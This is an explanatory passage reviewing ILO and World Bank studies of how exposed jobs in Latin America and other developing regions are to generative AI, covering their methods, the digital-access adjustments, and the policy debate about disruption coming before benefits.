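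A language model may rate its own abilities inaccurately. Gmyrek and colleagues defend the method by citing a study in which GPT-4's ratings closely matched those of 70 AI experts. That match makes careless scoring less likely, but the experts were also rating a technology that few companies had used yet.

The researchers then calculated each occupation's mean score and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. An occupation has automation exposure if the mean is above 0.6 and the mean minus the standard deviation is above 0.5, so GenAI could do most of its tasks. It has augmentation exposure if the mean is below 0.4 but the mean plus the standard deviation is above 0.6. GenAI could do some tasks in these jobs, but most would still need people. Occupations between the two groups form "the big unknown", and the rest count as unaffected. The scores below are invented.

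| Occupation | Scores for five tasks | Mean | Standard deviation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerk | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Automation (0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64) |
| Teacher | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.29 | Augmentation (0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65) |
| Shop manager | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.06 | Big unknown |
| Bricklayer | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | Unaffected |

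The teacher's job qualifies for augmentation because GenAI could write tests and plan lessons, even though it could not supervise a classroom.

Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 percent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean are exposed to generative AI. Their country estimates are slightly lower, from about 26 percent in the least exposed countries to 38 percent in Costa Rica, compared with an average of 43 percent in high-income countries. They estimate that 2 to 5 percent of jobs are exposed to automation. For augmentation, the paper gives 8 to 12 percent in some passages and 8 to 14 percent in others.

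The largest group, at 14 to 21 percent, is the big unknown. Gmyrek and colleagues expected what happens to these jobs to depend partly on AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own using other software. Agents are now in wide use, so some of these jobs have probably moved closer to automation. The most likely are in customer service, which Gmyrek and colleagues singled out as a field where the balance could shift quickly. The 2 to 5 percent estimate reflects what GPT-4 could do in 2023 and is probably too low for current systems.

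Workers exposed to automation are typically young, educated urban women with formal jobs in finance or government. On average, women's jobs are twice as likely as men's to be exposed. Exposure to augmentation is more even between the sexes and is most common in education, health and personal services. Workers in this group include self-employed hairdressers and motorcycle drivers as well as architects. Few low-paid occupations have much exposure of either kind, so the first effects should fall mainly on the middle class.

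Losing the jobs exposed to automation could still do a lot of damage in economies with so much informal work. Gmyrek and colleagues point out that informal workers in developing countries rarely move into better-paid formal jobs. A bank clerk who loses her job to software and starts selling food from home may therefore never get another job with a pension.

### Who uses a computer at work

A worker without a computer can't gain much from GenAI, the team assumed, however suitable her tasks are. They therefore split each exposure category by the predicted probability that a worker uses a computer on the job. In the paper's example, a group of workers has an average probability of 0.23 of being in an augmentation occupation and 0.7 of using a computer at work:

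*exposed, with a computer: 0.23 × 0.7 = 0.161*

*exposed, without a computer: 0.23 × 0.3 = 0.069*

About 16 percent of the group could thus benefit in practice, while 7 percent have suitable jobs but lack the equipment.

Across the 16 countries with the necessary data, about 17 million jobs could be augmented by GenAI but are held by workers who don't use digital technology at work. These make up 44 percent of women's augmentation jobs and 50 percent of men's. The digital gap is wider among the poor. According to the World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, 8.5 percent of poor workers in Brazil have jobs that could benefit from GenAI, but only 40 percent of those workers use digital technology at work, so just 3.4 percent of poor workers are in a position to benefit. Among other workers, 14 percent have such jobs and 60 percent of those use digital technology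 at work, so 8.4 percent are in a position to benefit.

The estimate of 17 million may be too high, because people can also use GenAI on a phone. A hairdresser can ask a chatbot to write an advertisement without a computer in the salon. But a computer is of little use for most GenAI tools without an internet connection, and the gap grew when the team required both computer and internet use at work.

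The "buffer" in the paper's title is the possibility that a lack of technology protects jobs from automation. It doesn't protect them in most of the region, because nearly all workers exposed to automation already use computers. The exceptions are Nicaragua, Guatemala and Honduras, where the model predicts that about half of these workers do not use a computer. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that this may protect them for a time. But the household surveys for Nicaragua and Guatemala date from 2014, and the model used national income and internet figures from the same year, so much of this protection may have disappeared before the paper came out.

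### The worldwide paper

*Disruption without Dividend?* uses a newer index, which the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, released in 2025. The index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's classification of occupations and combines AI ratings with expert checks and a survey of 1,640 workers. According to the ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, a quarter of the world's jobs are potentially exposed by this measure, and they will most likely be transformed rather than replaced.

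The index replaces the old categories with four "gradients". In Gradient 1, average exposure is low but varies a lot between tasks, while in Gradient 4, exposure is high for nearly all tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues treat the first two gradients as leaning toward augmentation and the last two as leaning toward automation. The "big unknown" is no longer a separate group, so the shares in the two papers are not directly comparable.

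For countries without detailed occupational data, the team used exposure averages from a similar country, matched by job mix, income, internet use, region and population. Across the 135 countries, about 17 percent of jobs are in Gradients 1 and 2 and 8 percent in Gradients 3 and 4. Total exposure averages about 32 percent of employment in high-income countries and 15 percent in low-income ones. Most of the difference comes from exposure to automation, because rich countries have far more office workers. The potential for augmentation varies much less.

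The results on internet access cover only 49 countries, with 43 percent of global employment, and leave out China for lack of data. Of the 441.8 million jobs in the augmentation gradients in these countries, 66.9 million (15.1 percent) are held by people without internet access. Access differs greatly between countries. Shop assistants make up 6.7 percent of employment in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of them are online in Poland, compared with only 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau. In Mali, 12 percent of workers have exposed jobs and just a tenth of those workers have internet access, so only 1.2 percent of the workforce could use GenAI in an exposed job.

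The fall from nearly half of augmentation jobs to 15 percent is not evidence of progress. The 2024 paper measured whether people used a computer at work. The later one mostly counts people as connected if they have internet at home or use it in daily life, even if they never use a computer at work. It also covers richer countries and uses a different index.

### Correcting for differences in tasks

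In 2024, Gmyrek and colleagues could not tell whether giving an occupation the same score in every country overstated or understated exposure in poor countries. In 2026, they concluded that it overstated exposure there. They used skills surveys from 46 countries to measure four aspects of each occupation: computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work (such as solving unfamiliar problems) and non-routine dealings with people.

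They then estimated how these aspects relate to GenAI exposure on average across the countries, and used that relationship to predict a new score for each occupation in each country. A bookkeeper in a country where bookkeepers rarely use computers would get a lower score than a bookkeeper in a country where they always do. They then averaged the new scores over each country's workers. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, Japan and Singapore rose, and exposure became more closely correlated with national income.

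The direction of the correction is plausible, but its size is uncertain. In the World Bank's surveys of poorer countries, many people did not answer the questions about tasks, with non-response on reading, for example, averaging 38 percent. The team therefore predicted the other task measures from workers' computer use, using the relationship between the two in the OECD survey, which covers mostly richer countries. The finding that workers in poorer countries do less analytical work therefore largely reflects their lower computer use. The method could easily miss the analytical work of a trader who works out prices and credit in her head.

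Gmyrek and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong correlation between measures predicted this way and measures built from people's actual answers. But the correction partly overlaps with the adjustment for internet access, so applying both in full would count some of the digital divide twice. The team also chose not to move occupations between gradients after the correction, so the 441.8 million figure is still based on the uncorrected scores and is probably too high for the poorer countries.

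A World Bank reviewer reran the code for the study by Gmyrek and colleagues in January 2026 and reproduced every exhibit. This rules out many calculation errors but doesn't test the study's assumptions.

### Whether disruption comes before benefits

When the ILO announced the 2026 paper, it warned that many developing countries risk disruption before they see benefits. In poorer countries, many of the workers GenAI could help are offline, while most of those it could replace are online. Losses could therefore come quickly, and gains only once infrastructure improves.

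Poor internet connections give some protection to jobs exposed to automation, which the paper calls a "small buffer" in its introduction and "no buffer" in its conclusion. "Small buffer" is closer to its results. In low-income countries, 13.2 percent of college graduates are exposed to automation, and 72 percent of those are online, which leaves more than a quarter offline. The contrast with the 2024 finding for Central America may also come from the change in measure and from newer data. The 2026 access results include Guatemala and Honduras, with surveys from 2023, but not Nicaragua.

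A worker's internet access is also an imperfect guide to how soon she might lose her job, because her employer makes that decision. A bank can replace a clerk who has no internet at home, and it may keep one who does if her wages are lower than the cost of the new system. According to the 2024 paper, basic GenAI licenses cost $20 to $30 per user per month, too much for many small businesses in the region. Low wages and high software costs could delay both the disruption and the benefits, even where everyone is connected.

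The strongest support for the claim comes from outsourcing, where the customer is in another country and local infrastructure does not protect workers. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betai and Chen of a large online labor marketplace, where most clients are in rich countries and many freelancers are in poorer ones. After ChatGPT's release, outsourced positions fell by an average of 39 percent and the value of contracts by 48 percent. A small group of freelancers moved to more complex and valuable work. However, online freelancing is a small part of employment in most developing countries.

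Evidence from 2026 gives less support to the idea of early economy-wide disruption. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, ChatGPT has displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones, and employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. In South Asia, GenAI is already changing jobs, especially at firms with international ties, which fits the outsourcing evidence.

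None of this refutes the claim outright, because the claim concerns the order of losses and gains within poorer countries and could hold even if rich countries lost more jobs. But if employment is growing in the most exposed sectors, disruption has not yet spread far beyond particular kinds of outsourced work. The other half of the paper's title has better support, since the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay at current levels.

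The task correction also weakens the case for expecting early disruption. If clerks in poorer countries do more manual work and less computer work than the standard scores assume, GenAI will be less able to help or replace them.

Gmyrek and colleagues worry about a longer-term harm that could occur even if no one loses a job soon. In today's rich countries, office work gave many women their first paid jobs and young people a first step toward better ones. If GenAI does this work before poorer countries have created many such jobs, women and young people there may never get the same opportunity. They call this a "white-collar bypass". Researchers can't test for it with current employment figures, which don't count jobs that employers never created.

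The Bank's presentation is more hopeful. According to *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), its press release for the *World Development Report*, 4.5 percent of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. GenAI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in rich countries. The background paper has much the same pattern before it adjusts for internet access. The Bank also warns in the press release that developing countries could fall behind without better power supplies, connections and skills, so the press release and the paper differ mainly in emphasis.

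### Policy views and later research

Winkler set out his policy views most directly in a Brookings commentary with two World Bank colleagues, *Artificial intelligence is transforming middle-class jobs. Can it also help the poor?* (López-Calva, Rodríguez-Castelán and Winkler, 2025). They argue that governments must improve infrastructure and education quickly or GenAI will widen global inequality. In Mexico, workers in the richest fifth of households are 5.6 times as likely as those in the poorest fifth to use a computer and have a job that GenAI could augment. Poorer regions face more basic obstacles, since more than a billion people in the developing world lack reliable electricity.

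They count electricity as infrastructure, along with computers, phones and fast internet. They argue for teaching foundational skills, such as the reading a worker needs to check whether a chatbot's answer makes sense. The 2024 paper adds that governments should encourage businesses to use digital technology productively, for example by increasing competition, because a connection alone may not change how people work. It also recommends training throughout working life and stronger social protection for people who lose their jobs.

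López-Calva and colleagues hope GenAI will help the poor mainly through schools and clinics. It could tailor lessons to each pupil, help less-skilled health workers make decisions and extend telemedicine. A farmer whose own job has no exposure to GenAI could benefit if her children learn more or a rural nurse recognizes an illness sooner. Winkler's studies of exposure can't measure such gains because they cover only how GenAI might affect people in their own jobs.

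The effects of AI are better documented in education than in health care. According to the World Bank, AI tutoring programs have meaningfully improved learning in several countries. But only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, and few health projects have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use.

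Winkler's next work with Gmyrek is about whether GenAI can spread expertise. In several experiments, less experienced or less skilled workers gained the most from GenAI, perhaps because it gave them knowledge that experts already had. Those experiments mostly covered programmers, writers and customer support staff, who have better digital skills than most workers in developing countries. The 2026 paper cites a forthcoming study by Gmyrek and Winkler, *Technology, expertise and economic development*. The World Bank lists a background paper they wrote with Hector Segura and Shu Yu, *Generative AI and the Global Redistribution of Expertise*, which may be the same study under a new title.
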